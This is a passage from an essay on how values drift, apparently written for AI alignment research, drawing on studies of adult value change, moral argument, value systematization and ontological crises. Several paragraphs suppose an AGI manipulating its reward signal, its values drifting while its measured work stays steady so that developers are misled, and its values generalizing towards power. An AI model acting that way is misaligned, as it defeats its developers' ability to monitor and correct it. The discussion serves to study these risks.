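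More recent work has looked at longer periods. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures from six panel studies in five countries, some of which ran for decades. His model allowed each person a separate trend, and he concluded that people change persistently as they move through life, but only a little compared with the stable differences between them. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that Lersch's model was the best fit for 297 of the measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the active updating model for none. They put the average change he found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would move a person from the exact middle of the population to ahead of about 53 per cent of it.

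Edelmann and colleagues argue that nearly everyone changes a little on most things, so researchers should measure how much adults change instead of asking whether they do. In their analysis of 609 items, change within persons usually accounted for a small share of the lasting variation. That share was smaller among American college graduates than among people without a degree. This is some evidence against the idea that people practised in argument keep revising what they care about, although graduates may have done much of their revising before the panels began.

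People's own expectations are a poor substitute for panel data. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described what they called the "end of history illusion". They asked more than 19,000 people, aged 18 to 68, how much they had changed in the past decade or how much they would change in the next. At every age, people reported more past change than they predicted for the future, in their values as well as their personalities and tastes. The main criticism is that the researchers compared predictions with memories. For values, they had no record of what the same people had said ten years earlier, so the gap could come from people exaggerating past change rather than underestimating future change. The panel studies make such exaggeration quite plausible. The gap could also arise without any mistake, because someone who expects to change but has no idea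 in which direction does best to guess that she will stay the same.

### Twin studies and the adult learner

Byrnes thinks the brain never stops updating its desires, even if most opinions are settled by early adulthood. His main evidence comes from research on heredity.

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are probably part of the reason. Studies of adopted children can show how much a shared home makes genetically unrelated people alike. Byrnes concludes from the overall evidence on adult personality that genes matter considerably and that differences between parents matter very little, leaving aside abuse and neglect. Parents influence how their children behave, but this influence fades once the children grow up.

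Some people think this refutes learning from scratch, since a child who learned her values from experience should have learned them from her parents. Byrnes replies that this follows only if she can't later unlearn what she learned at home. In his view, adults try out many ways of living as they move house, change jobs and fall in love, and they keep the ones that suit their innate drives. These drives differ between people for genetic reasons, so identical twins tend to end up with similar values. He adds that even in childhood, parents have little control over a person's rewards. A girl who enjoys defiant thoughts might have them 3,000 times a day, and each one brings its reward at exactly the right moment. Her parents may praise her a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and she may not like the praise.

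The point about praise weakens the argument for lifelong learning. If parents never had much control over the rewards, their lack of influence on adults is no evidence that adults keep learning. The girl's own drives could have finished shaping her values by 18, and twin studies would have found much the same result. The fading of parents' influence does support Byrnes, because an influence that is present at 10 and gone at 30 must have been unlearned in between.

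Byrnes allows for exceptions. Regional accents often last for life, he suggests, because a part of the cortex almost stops learning after childhood. Some childhood phobias also persist, because they prevent the experiences that would correct them. And some people never discover a way of life they would have loved, because they never try it.

His critics think this last case is more typical. Someone who learns early that approval is the best reward may go into politics, where approval keeps coming, and so never encounter anything that would change her mind. People who enjoy playing the violin mostly learned it young, and an adult beginner may give up long before it becomes enjoyable. Genes can also act without affecting innate drives. A small, weak boy has more reason than others to fear aggressive people, so he may grow up anxious even if his drives are the same as everyone else's. And heritability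 describes differences within one population, so it cannot show how far the whole population would move if everyone's circumstances changed.

Another difficulty is that twin studies of personality are weaker evidence about moral values than about everyday preferences. As Byrnes remarks, personality questionnaires mostly pick up choices that a person makes often and finds pleasant or unpleasant each time. An introvert who goes to a party soon finds out whether she enjoys it, but she may hold a belief about the moral standing of bees for years without encountering any reward that could correct it. Byrnes also cites the change in American opinion on gay marriage, and survey evidence supports the view that adults changed their minds in that case. The marijuana results are a reason not to assume the same of every shift in public opinion.

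Adults can give stable answers about their values even if they keep learning throughout life. If a woman's drives, work and friends stay the same, learning will keep returning her values to roughly the same place whenever they shift. In three interviews, her answers would look the same as those of someone who had stopped learning. The difference would appear only if her rewards changed, as they do in depression.

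### Random walks and set points

Two simple models show why this matters over long periods. In both, many copies of an agent start with the same value at the same strength, and each then meets its own series of small, random influences, of size σ per year. In a random walk, nothing undoes these influences. Their variances add up, so after t years the variance across the copies is σ²t and the standard deviation is σ√t.

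In the other model, something also pulls every copy back towards a set point, more strongly the further away the copy is. In each short interval dt, a copy at distance x from the set point moves back by kx·dt, where k is the strength of the pull. The random influences add σ² a year to the variance, and the pull removes 2k times the variance a year. These balance when the variance is σ²/(2k), so the spread levels off at σ/√(2k).

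If σ is 1 per square-root year and k is 0.5 a year, the spread develops as follows.

| Years | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Pull towards a set point | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The models hardly differ in the first year, so a developer who watched a system for twelve months would learn little about where its values would be after 25 years. Active updating is a random walk if the new considerations average zero. Settled dispositions resemble the other model when its pull is strong. With k at 0.5, only 37 per cent of a disturbance remains after two years and 14 per cent after four, which a noisy survey would make hard to distinguish from a completely settled disposition.

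People fit the set-point model better if the set point can move. The rebound among the Finnish migrants looks like a pull back towards a set point. So do the activists' scores, which correlated almost as strongly over 18 years as between consecutive interviews. But the activists also moved steadily towards conservation, and many Americans changed their minds about gay marriage and did not change back. On Byrnes's account, the set point is whatever a person's innate drives favour in her present circumstances, so it should shift when she grows older or when the people around her start to approve of different things.

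Over a human lifetime, it may not matter much whether values drift in a pure random walk or in one with a pull. If the 0.07 standard deviations in ten years came from a pure random walk, σ would be about 0.02, and forty years would produce a spread of only 0.14. If a brain-like AGI thought a hundred times as fast as a person, and its drift depended on the amount of thinking rather than calendar time, the same random walk would produce a spread of 1.4 in forty years. That would be enough to take many copies from the middle of the human range to its edges. With a pull that sped up to match, the spread would reach its limit sooner, but the limit would be no higher.

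The obvious candidate for pulling a brain-like AGI's values back to a set point is its reward function, including any mistakes in it, but this would act only on values that regularly meet with reward. An AGI rewarded for finishing tasks might have a firm set point for diligence and practically none for justice, so its idea of justice could change while every measure of its work stayed steady. Approval from the people it works with could help keep its values stable, as friends in a congregation do for a person, but only as long as those people's own opinions didn't change. Developers might instead keep a copy of the system's early values and pull it back towards that copy at intervals, but this would also undo any improvement it had made since.

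## Change through moral argument

A moral argument typically shows someone that she holds several judgements that cannot all be right. The philosopher James Rachels, for example, argues that modern meat production causes a great deal of suffering, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it. A student who accepts both claims but sees nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed meat has to give up one of these judgements. She could decide that eating it is wrong, that pleasure is a good enough reason after all, or that farms are less cruel than Rachels believes. Logic alone does not determine which judgement she should give up, so the same argument could move two students in opposite directions.

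Someone who changes her mind about meat may report the new judgement on a questionnaire and still buy bacon, as the woman in the earlier example did a week after talking to her friend. A person's values have changed only if the new judgement lasts and affects what she feels and does.

### Intuition and consistency

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how often reasoning starts such a change. In 2001 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which someone who hears about an act immediately feels approval or disapproval, and this feeling leads to her judgement. She usually reasons afterwards, mainly to justify the judgement to other people. Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, college-age siblings who choose to have protected sex while on holiday abroad. Many people continue to condemn them after running out of reasons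 that fit the story, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

The story may be weaker evidence than it seems. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, criticise the usual interpretation of it. A participant might, for instance, doubt that the siblings will come to no harm. She would then have a reason for disapproving, even though the storyteller had tried to exclude it.

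In Haidt's model, people's moral views can change when they gain a new intuition, either from another person's argument or, occasionally, from imagining a situation from a different point of view. But Haidt thought people rarely overturn an intuition by private reflection, so most moral change should come from contact with others.

In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar gave reasoning a larger role. They described moral consistency reasoning, in which people compare their reactions to concrete cases and look for a morally relevant difference between them. A well-known argument by the philosopher Peter Singer works this way. Most people think that a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if he ruins an expensive pair of shoes. But they don't think he has to give the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. Someone who has both reactions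 and can't find a difference that justifies them is under pressure to revise one. Campbell and Kumar think this can change the person's feelings as well as their beliefs. In Byrnes's model, this could happen through a new association, with the thought of the distant child taking some of its valence from the thought of the child in the pond.

Haidt, Campbell and Kumar all treat intuitions as the basis of moral judgement. They disagree about how much people change when they notice a conflict between their own intuitions and nobody is pressing them to resolve it.

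### When a principle gives way to a case

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) created such a conflict without arguing for any conclusion. Their participants, recruited online, judged a series of short stories. For one group, the last story was the Transplant dilemma, in which killing one patient for his organs could save five others. People overwhelmingly think this would be wrong. The other group read a story with no moral content instead. Everyone then rated on a 0-to-100 slider how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should always take "whatever means necessary" to save the most lives.

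Most people agree strongly with this principle when they read it on its own. Participants who had just read the Transplant dilemma agreed with it 0.79 standard deviations less than the control group did. About six hours later, the difference was still 0.59. The experimenters had left numbers off the slider and mixed the principle in with unrelated statements so that participants would find it harder to repeat their earlier answers from memory.

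In a second experiment, some participants saw the principle for the first time after the six-hour delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read about the transplant would have agreed with the principle more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had about 67 per cent of the time (50 per cent would mean no effect). Horne and colleagues conclude that participants had revised their belief while reading the dilemma, before anyone asked them about it. This supports Campbell and Kumar's view that people can change without social pressure, although the conflict here was between a case and a principle rather than between two cases. But the comparison included only 53 people. In each experiment, about two-thirds of the participants did not return for the second part, though their earlier answers were broadly similar to those of the people who did.

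A more serious doubt is whether people's values changed. Someone may agree with "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder, then read about the transplant and realise what the sentence implies. In that case, her understanding of the sentence changed but her values didn't. Horne and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think it plausible that people had killing in mind from the start. Six hours is also much shorter than the years between interviews in the panel studies, where most changes of opinion turned out to be temporary.

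Participants kept their judgement about the patient and weakened the general rule. Singer hopes for the opposite, that people will keep a principle about saving lives and change how they spend their money.

### From the classroom to the canteen

Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed the evidence on whether moral arguments affect conduct and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. These suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

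Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) later ran a better test, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They divided 1,332 students from four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read Rachels's article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Students in this group could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on charity. Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who studied meat ethics would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

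About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat-ethics group, while it stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

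In the original study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and the film might have caused most of the effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed both problems in a follow-up with 730 students. All of them studied meat ethics, mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat, and about half saw the film in class. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others not taking the classes.

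| Share of purchases containing meat | All purchases, before → after | $4.99 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020: charity group | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2020: meat-ethics group | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023: students not in the classes | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |
| 2023: meat ethics without the film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
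| 2023: meat ethics with the film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |

Reading and discussion alone probably had some effect, but the evidence is thin. The fall from 30 to 25 per cent was barely statistically significant, and the fall from 50 to 47 per cent could easily be chance. The film may have added to the effect on purchases, though it had no visible effect on opinions. In another test in the 2020 study, the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used them, and about 10 per cent of that third chose something vegetarian or vegan, whichever topic they had studied. The test therefore found no effect, but with so few vouchers used, it could have missed a small one.

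Very few students became vegetarians. In 2020, the researchers looked through the receipts of everyone who had bought little meat after the class and found one apparent convert. Most of the reduction came from many people buying meat slightly less often. In Byrnes's model, this looks like the score of a meat meal falling modestly for many students, rather than a few students strictly following a new rule.

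It is not clear that the argument caused this by changing what students believed. In 2020, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of only −0.13 with the share of meat in a student's later purchases, so it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Sparse data must explain some of this weakness, since many students had only a few relevant receipts. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also suggest that a class could change someone's immediate reaction to ham without changing her opinion, or lead her to act on an opinion she already had. Students also seem to influence one another. At the end of each discussion in the follow-up, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent did so, but the figure ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would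 pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest, as Haidt would expect.

The effect lasted at least several weeks in the 2020 study, with no sign of fading. The researchers hoped to follow students for a year or more in the next study, but the pandemic prevented it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a related experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who gave economics students about 55 minutes of teaching on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. However, Jalil's team reported in a later paper (2023) that the reduction had lasted three years. It is therefore uncertain how long a single lesson affects behaviour, and none of these experiments tested what happens when someone keeps returning to an argument.

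An argument intended to make people more generous may have made some students in the charity group less willing to try. The group had discussed Singer's article, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when that money could save a life. Its members were less inclined to say that they planned to avoid expensive luxuries than students who had discussed meat, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They may have reacted against the challenge, or they may have learned that Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury and realised how much he was asking them to give up.

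### People who argue about ethics for a living

An hour of discussion can change what students buy, but professional ethicists, who have had decades of it, behaved no better than other professors in a series of studies by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. The studies covered charitable donations, blood and organ donation, voting and other political participation, replies to students' emails, and contact with the professors' own mothers. They also covered missing library books, rudeness and litter at conferences, and membership of the Nazi party among German professors in the 1930s.

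According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, a summary of one of these surveys, almost 60 per cent of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19.6 per cent of professors outside philosophy. The diets the three groups reported were much more alike.

These comparisons cannot show what studying ethics does to a particular person. People with unusual moral opinions may be more likely to become ethicists, and perhaps some who enter the field would otherwise have behaved worse than average. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long practice in moral reasoning reliably changes conduct.

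Schwitzgebel and colleagues discuss two ways of reconciling the results for ethicists with those for students. Ethicists may behave like the people around them, most of whom are not ethicists, whereas a class can change a student's idea of what her peers do. Or ethicists may have made most of the changes philosophy was likely to inspire as undergraduates, and settled since. If ethicists have settled, a brain-like AGI's values might also change early and then stabilise. If ethicists are held back by their peers, an AGI that worked mainly with copies of itself might lack that restraint, because the copies could all find the same argument convincing.

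### Recasting old values as special cases

The arguments so far have each set one judgement against another. Philosophers sometimes go further and try to replace a whole collection of values with a single principle. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that advanced AI systems might do the same. He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He mainly had artificial neural networks in mind, and he accepts that the idea is very speculative.

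His clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally. A man might care about his sister, his neighbours and his colleagues, and try to keep his promises. He notices that acting on these values usually makes someone's life go better, and he adopts everyone's welfare as his basic value. This new value explains why his old ones seemed right and helps with questions they left open, such as what he owes to strangers abroad, or which of two promises to break when he can't keep both.

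Then his sister asks him for £3,000 for a course, and he believes that the same money would do far more good for people he will never meet. Under his new principle, being his sister gives her no special claim to the money. If he refuses her for this reason, he has lost one of the values that the principle was meant to summarise. In a similar example from Ngo, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is only a means to good results, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

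Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving existing values and goals. Utilitarianism attracts people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. Most people systematize their morality less than that. They may extend their concern beyond the people around them, for example, but keep special duties to their families. They also rarely systematize their preferences outside morality, such as their taste in food. Even in morality, the habit of systematizing may be partly learned. A commenter on Ngo's essay cites Haidt's finding that educated Westerners are especially inclined to justify every moral judgement in terms of harm.

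Another commenter, Thane, asks why an agent would rewrite its values at all. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and discovers that W summarises them, it can use W as a shortcut and occasionally check that W still serves X, Y and Z. On this view, people move from loyalty to utilitarianism only because they forget which value was the shortcut. Ngo replies that the original values were never well defined. Someone who values honesty may have no settled view on what counts as lying or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness. They can use a broader principle to answer such questions, but the answers may change what the original value meant to them.

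Ngo's reply explains why an agent would want to settle these questions but not why it would settle them with a simpler principle. One reader points out that people usually just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Another compares moral skill to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and full of exceptions as the experts improve. Someone could resolve every conflict between honesty and kindness by adding an exception, which would make their values more consistent but also more complicated.

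Jan, also commenting on the essay, doubts that many people have systematized their values, even among those who say they have. He thinks people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians often have a "somewhat confused verbal part" that conflicts with other parts of the mind and sometimes suppresses them. Someone like this would say that all lives count equally and then feel terrible about refusing her sister. Another commenter compares the stated principle to a map and the underlying values to the territory, which stays the same when someone redraws the map.

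Ngo had argued earlier in the same exchange that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that an account of what all brains constantly do cannot explain this difference. He also thought it undesirable to either systematize or preserve one's values completely. His point about individual differences is a fair answer to the claim that systematization is nothing special, but it doesn't show how deep the change goes. The evidence on meat partly supports Jan's suspicion. In the follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that students who agreed that factory-farmed meat was unethical still had meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for students who didn't agree. Their stated judgement was somewhat related to their behaviour, but many evidently had other motives that it had not displaced. How much of a committed utilitarian's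 concern for strangers comes from innate compassion is a separate question.

### An agent that reasons for longer

People hold many moral beliefs but, as Horne and colleagues suggest, may only ever have a handful in mind at once, so many conflicts could go unnoticed. A brain-like AGI with more time and a better memory could look for them systematically. An agent with n judgements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 judgements. If one pair in 10,000 conflicted (an invented figure), the agent would find about 50 conflicts. A person might come across only a few of these in her life. Conflicts between three judgements, like those in Rachels's argument, would add to the total.

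A more consistent agent would therefore probably change more at first. Later it could change less, because an opponent would have fewer contradictions to exploit. New situations would keep producing contradictions, but an agent that had already worked through its old judgements might change less from year to year than a person who had never examined hers. Developers who tested an AGI before it had done this work could easily be misled about its mature values.

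How far the AGI's values moved would depend on which judgements it gave up. If it treated its judgements about particular cases as fixed, as Horne's participants did with the transplant case, it would keep correcting its principles to fit them. Reasoning would then limit drift, but the principles would have many exceptions. If it put simple principles first, it would give up its judgements about cases one after another. Each step might seem small and well justified, yet together they could lead to a conclusion that the AGI would have rejected at the start. Reasoning ability would not determine which of these happened, since the AGI could be perfectly consistent either way.

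Ngo expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains are smaller than artificial neural networks and learn from less data, so people need to simplify more. That argument is weaker for a brain-like AGI if it also learns from limited experience. A simpler set of values could turn out well or badly. Ngo suggests that an AGI that valued human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents, while one that valued curiosity and access to new tools might come to value power over the world. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad aim narrows to a specific one. For instance, someone who wants to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause.

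A highly systematic agent would also have fewer independent values to fall back on. Someone who is argued out of one of twenty separate commitments keeps the other nineteen. An AGI that had derived all twenty from a single principle could lose them together if it reinterpreted that principle, perhaps because the boundaries of a category such as "person" had changed.

Finally, the gap between judgement and conduct makes people less likely to act on bad arguments as well as good ones. A student who can't find the mistake in an argument for doing something terrible usually still doesn't do it, because her habits, her feelings and the people around her discourage it. A brain-like AGI might have a similar gap, since a new conclusion in its world model would not immediately change its value function. But developers would have good reasons to reward an AGI for acting on its stated conclusions, because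 this would make it more predictable and easier to supervise. The same training could make it quicker to act on a mistaken moral argument.

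## Change through reinterpretation of concepts

A value can change while the sentence that expresses it stays the same, as Clara's commitment to honesty did. Suppose a man resolves at twenty never to harm anyone, and by harm he means injury and theft. At fifty he still endorses the same sentence, but he now counts humiliating a junior colleague in a meeting as harm too, though nobody argued him into it. He also feels guilty about things he did at thirty that didn't trouble him then.

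His concept of harm now includes insults, so the value covers more cases. The concept has probably gained associations too, since the thought of a meeting now brings back the look on somebody's face. These associations change how he feels about cases the value already covered.

### Meat and the animal it came from

Experimenters can change an association in a few seconds. Most people who eat meat know where it comes from and dislike the idea of hurting animals. *Meat eaters by dissociation* (Kunst and Hohle, 2016) tested whether they manage to eat it by keeping these two thoughts apart. In the first experiment, 288 Norwegians saw a photograph of raw chicken, either whole, cut into parts or minced. People who saw processed meat felt less sorry for the bird than people who saw the whole chicken, and found it harder to think of the meat as something that had once been alive.

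In another experiment, participants felt less empathy and disgust when a roast pig had no head, which made them more willing to eat it and less interested in a vegetarian dish. Showing a living lamb in an advertisement for lamb chops had the opposite effect, as did listing "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork" on a restaurant menu. Both cues had the most effect on people who generally try not to connect meat with animals.

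In Byrnes's model, the word "pig" would give animal suffering more weight when someone thinks about dinner, as the argument about farming did for the woman with the bacon breakfast. Byrnes also suggests, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, why people might keep that weight low. They constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and they tend towards whichever feels better. If so, a person's concepts don't depend on evidence alone, because someone who enjoys pork has a motive to avoid thinking of it as a pig.

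The basic effect seems to be real. *Meat eaters by dissociation*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one replication, by Earle and colleagues in 2019, and classes it as successful. But in the chicken experiment the photograph stayed on the screen while people answered, so the results show how they felt with a reminder in front of them. The researchers asked about willingness to eat meat and did not measure what people ate afterward. Part of the effect also came from disgust, and a person can be disgusted by a pig's head without caring more about pigs.

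The reaction may also wear off. Kunst and Palacios Haugestad (2018) showed a pork roast with or without its head to people in Ecuador, where shoppers often see unprocessed meat, and in the United States, where they rarely do. The head increased empathy and disgust in both countries, but more among the Americans. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, though the two countries differ in many other ways. If a restaurant printed "pig" on its menu for ten years, its customers might eventually order the pork as happily as before.

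### Carrying a goal into a new model

The experiments only connected two familiar categories, "pig" and "pork". In an ontological shift, an agent replaces some of the basic categories it uses to describe the world, and a value can then no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and whose programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell from its definition which states of the world it wants.

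Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the reward is only a stand-in for what the programmers want, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it. A brain-like AGI would face both risks. A reward function written in terms of raw signals would still apply after the world model changed, but the agent might manipulate the reward. The values it had learned to attach to concepts such as "person" might not survive the change.

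De Blanc's own method translates the goal. The agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite list of possible states, and a utility function U₀ that gives every old state a number. It needs a mapping φ, where φ(o | s) is the degree to which the new state s corresponds to the old state o. For each new state, these degrees add up to 1. The utility of a new state is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U₀(o)

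with the sum taken over all the old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one from the old to the new, that make the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates its present state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A program adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the translations with the smallest total.

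He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. The table gives the best mapping the program found and the resulting utilities. The last row uses an invented goal, in which old square 2 is worth 10 and old square 3 is worth −10.

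| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponds to old square | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) and 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, with the invented goal | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would, which is to walk to the new right end. But in the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, so the agent never had to choose between them. They are now squares 5 and 4. De Blanc thinks square 5 is the natural choice but admits that square 4 is just about defensible.

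The method works less well for the invented goal. The middle square has no counterpart, so the method splits it between a good square and a bad one, and the agent ends up almost indifferent to it. The agent knows exactly which square it is on, so it has no uncertainty about its location that would justify averaging. It still has to decide how its old goal applies to a place its old model left out. An agent that valued persons and not things would have the same difficulty with a simulated mind that resembled a person in some ways and a thing in others. It could assign a 50% chance that the simulation was a person, but no further fact about the simulation would show whether it was one.

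De Blanc called the method ad hoc and offered it as a starting point. It is too slow for large models, and even in the corridor example the search reached several mappings, depending on where it started. It also compares the two models only by their predictions. If two states led to the same observations after every action, the method would have no basis for distinguishing them, even if one contained a creature in pain and the other a perfect imitation of one.

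The post *Ontological Crises* (2018) also complains that the examples in this literature are usually ones where people can easily tell what they would want. Suppose, as a harder case, that a woman believes everyone's vote should count equally, and a candidate then uses a new technology for copying minds to make a thousand copies of himself. If each copy is a separate person, the copies have a thousand votes, but if they are all the same person, they have one. Counting bodies, minds or life histories had always given the same total before, so she never had to decide which of them she was counting.

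### What people do instead

De Blanc ended by suggesting that researchers find out how human beings reinterpret their values in new ontologies. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, answers that they mostly don't. People keep their old categories and values, and add a few rules for consulting physics when it is useful. To face the problem fully, they would have to base their picture of the world on physics and translate everything they care about into that picture. An engineer can use quantum mechanics at work and still think in terms of chairs, children and dinner at home. Wei Dai finds this rather clever, because nobody has to decide which movements of particles count as pain, or which pattern of particles is oneself.

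This makes Wei Dai sceptical about a popular example. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear case, after which the person has to rebuild their preferences from scratch. He thinks it is at most a mild one, because removing the gods from a world that also contains oneself, other people and inert matter changes little and leaves nearly everything the believer cared about.

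A commenter objected that this depends on how the believer's values fit together. If she derived every duty from the single premise that one ought to do what God wants, she has no duties left once she drops the premise. Wei Dai doubted that anybody lives by such a system, however sincerely they profess it. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, which suggests that God's approval is one of many things they consider. When they stop considering it, they can still rely on the others. This seems right for most people, but it means the size of the crisis depends on how systematic someone's values were. An agent that had derived all its commitments from one principle, as Ngo's idea of value systematization allows, would be closer to the commenter's believer.

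Wei Dai also doubts that human values will necessarily look normal after such changes. Readers of his essay gave anecdotes on both sides. One had been depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning, then decided that he cared about things because he was built that way, and enjoyed life more than before. Another knew of two people whose compassion for suffering animals had led them to want nearly all animals exterminated, apart from a few pampered pets. The second story is more worrying for anyone designing an AGI, because those people had kept their original value and changed their minds only about what it covered and implied.

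### Denying the self and fearing death

A study of Tibetan Buddhists gives better evidence on how far a revised concept affects people's feelings. Buddhist teaching denies that a person has a lasting self, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people with a similar view of personal identity have less reason to dread their own deaths. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger, Rai and Garfield, 2018) compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics rejected the continuity of the self more strongly than any other group, but they also feared death the most and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. The researchers had expected them to fear death less and be more generous.

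The study compares groups, so it cannot show how the doctrine affects a particular monk. Perhaps people who are afraid of death are more likely to enter a monastery, or perhaps anyone who regularly thought about death as part of their work would be afraid of it. A Buddhist could add that agreeing with the doctrine is only a beginning, and that feeling its truth takes years of meditation. Still, the monastics had studied the idea far more seriously than most people study any philosophical claim, and there is no sign that it comforted them.

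The monastics' fear of death fits poorly with the suggestion that rehearsing a thought gradually changes how one feels. They presumably go over the doctrine a great deal, so the thought of their own death should have become less frightening. Within Byrnes's model, the most likely explanation is that fear of death prevents its own correction, as a phobia can. People may therefore be protected from the emotional effects of their metaphysical beliefs, whether those beliefs are good or bad.

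### How far "flourishing" would stretch

Byrnes expects an AGI to have less of this protection. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* examines a proposal for preventing specification gaming. Developers would find a concept such as human flourishing in the AGI's world model, give it a very high valence, and alter the learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade or be seriously challenged by another. Byrnes proposed a version of this plan in 2023 but now thinks less of it. His main objection is that it fixes the concept's valence but not the concept itself. He compares this to building on "shifting sand", because the AGI would have to keep learning about the world, and its idea of flourishing would gain and lose associations as it learned.

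The trouble would come when a new possibility fitted some of the concept's associations but not others. In a present-day example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might relieve his misery, but it would also take away what he most wants to keep. A person deciding whether this was helpful would consider it from several angles, notice how each felt, and arrive at some view. In Byrnes's account, she would be repeatedly consulting her innate social drives.

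An AGI without such drives would have nothing equivalent to consult. Byrnes does not claim to know what it would do instead, since that would depend on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the muddled old concept with better ones. These would start with neutral valence, so the AGI would stop caring about the matter altogether as a result of understanding it better.

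He thinks people underestimate the danger because of an illusion that concepts such as "flourishing" extend reliably to any situation, however odd. Many words both describe a thing and praise or blame it. "Firm" and "obstinate", for example, can describe the same behaviour with approval or disapproval. "Flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". A father who is asked whether people in a permanent, pleasant simulation would be flourishing will probably consider whether he would want that life for his daughter. If the idea appals him, he will answer that it isn't flourishing. The concept seems to cover this case only because he is using his whole moral sense to apply it. The same is true of "helpfulness" and "human values". An AGI could learn how people had used these words in the past without having the moral sense that guided their use.

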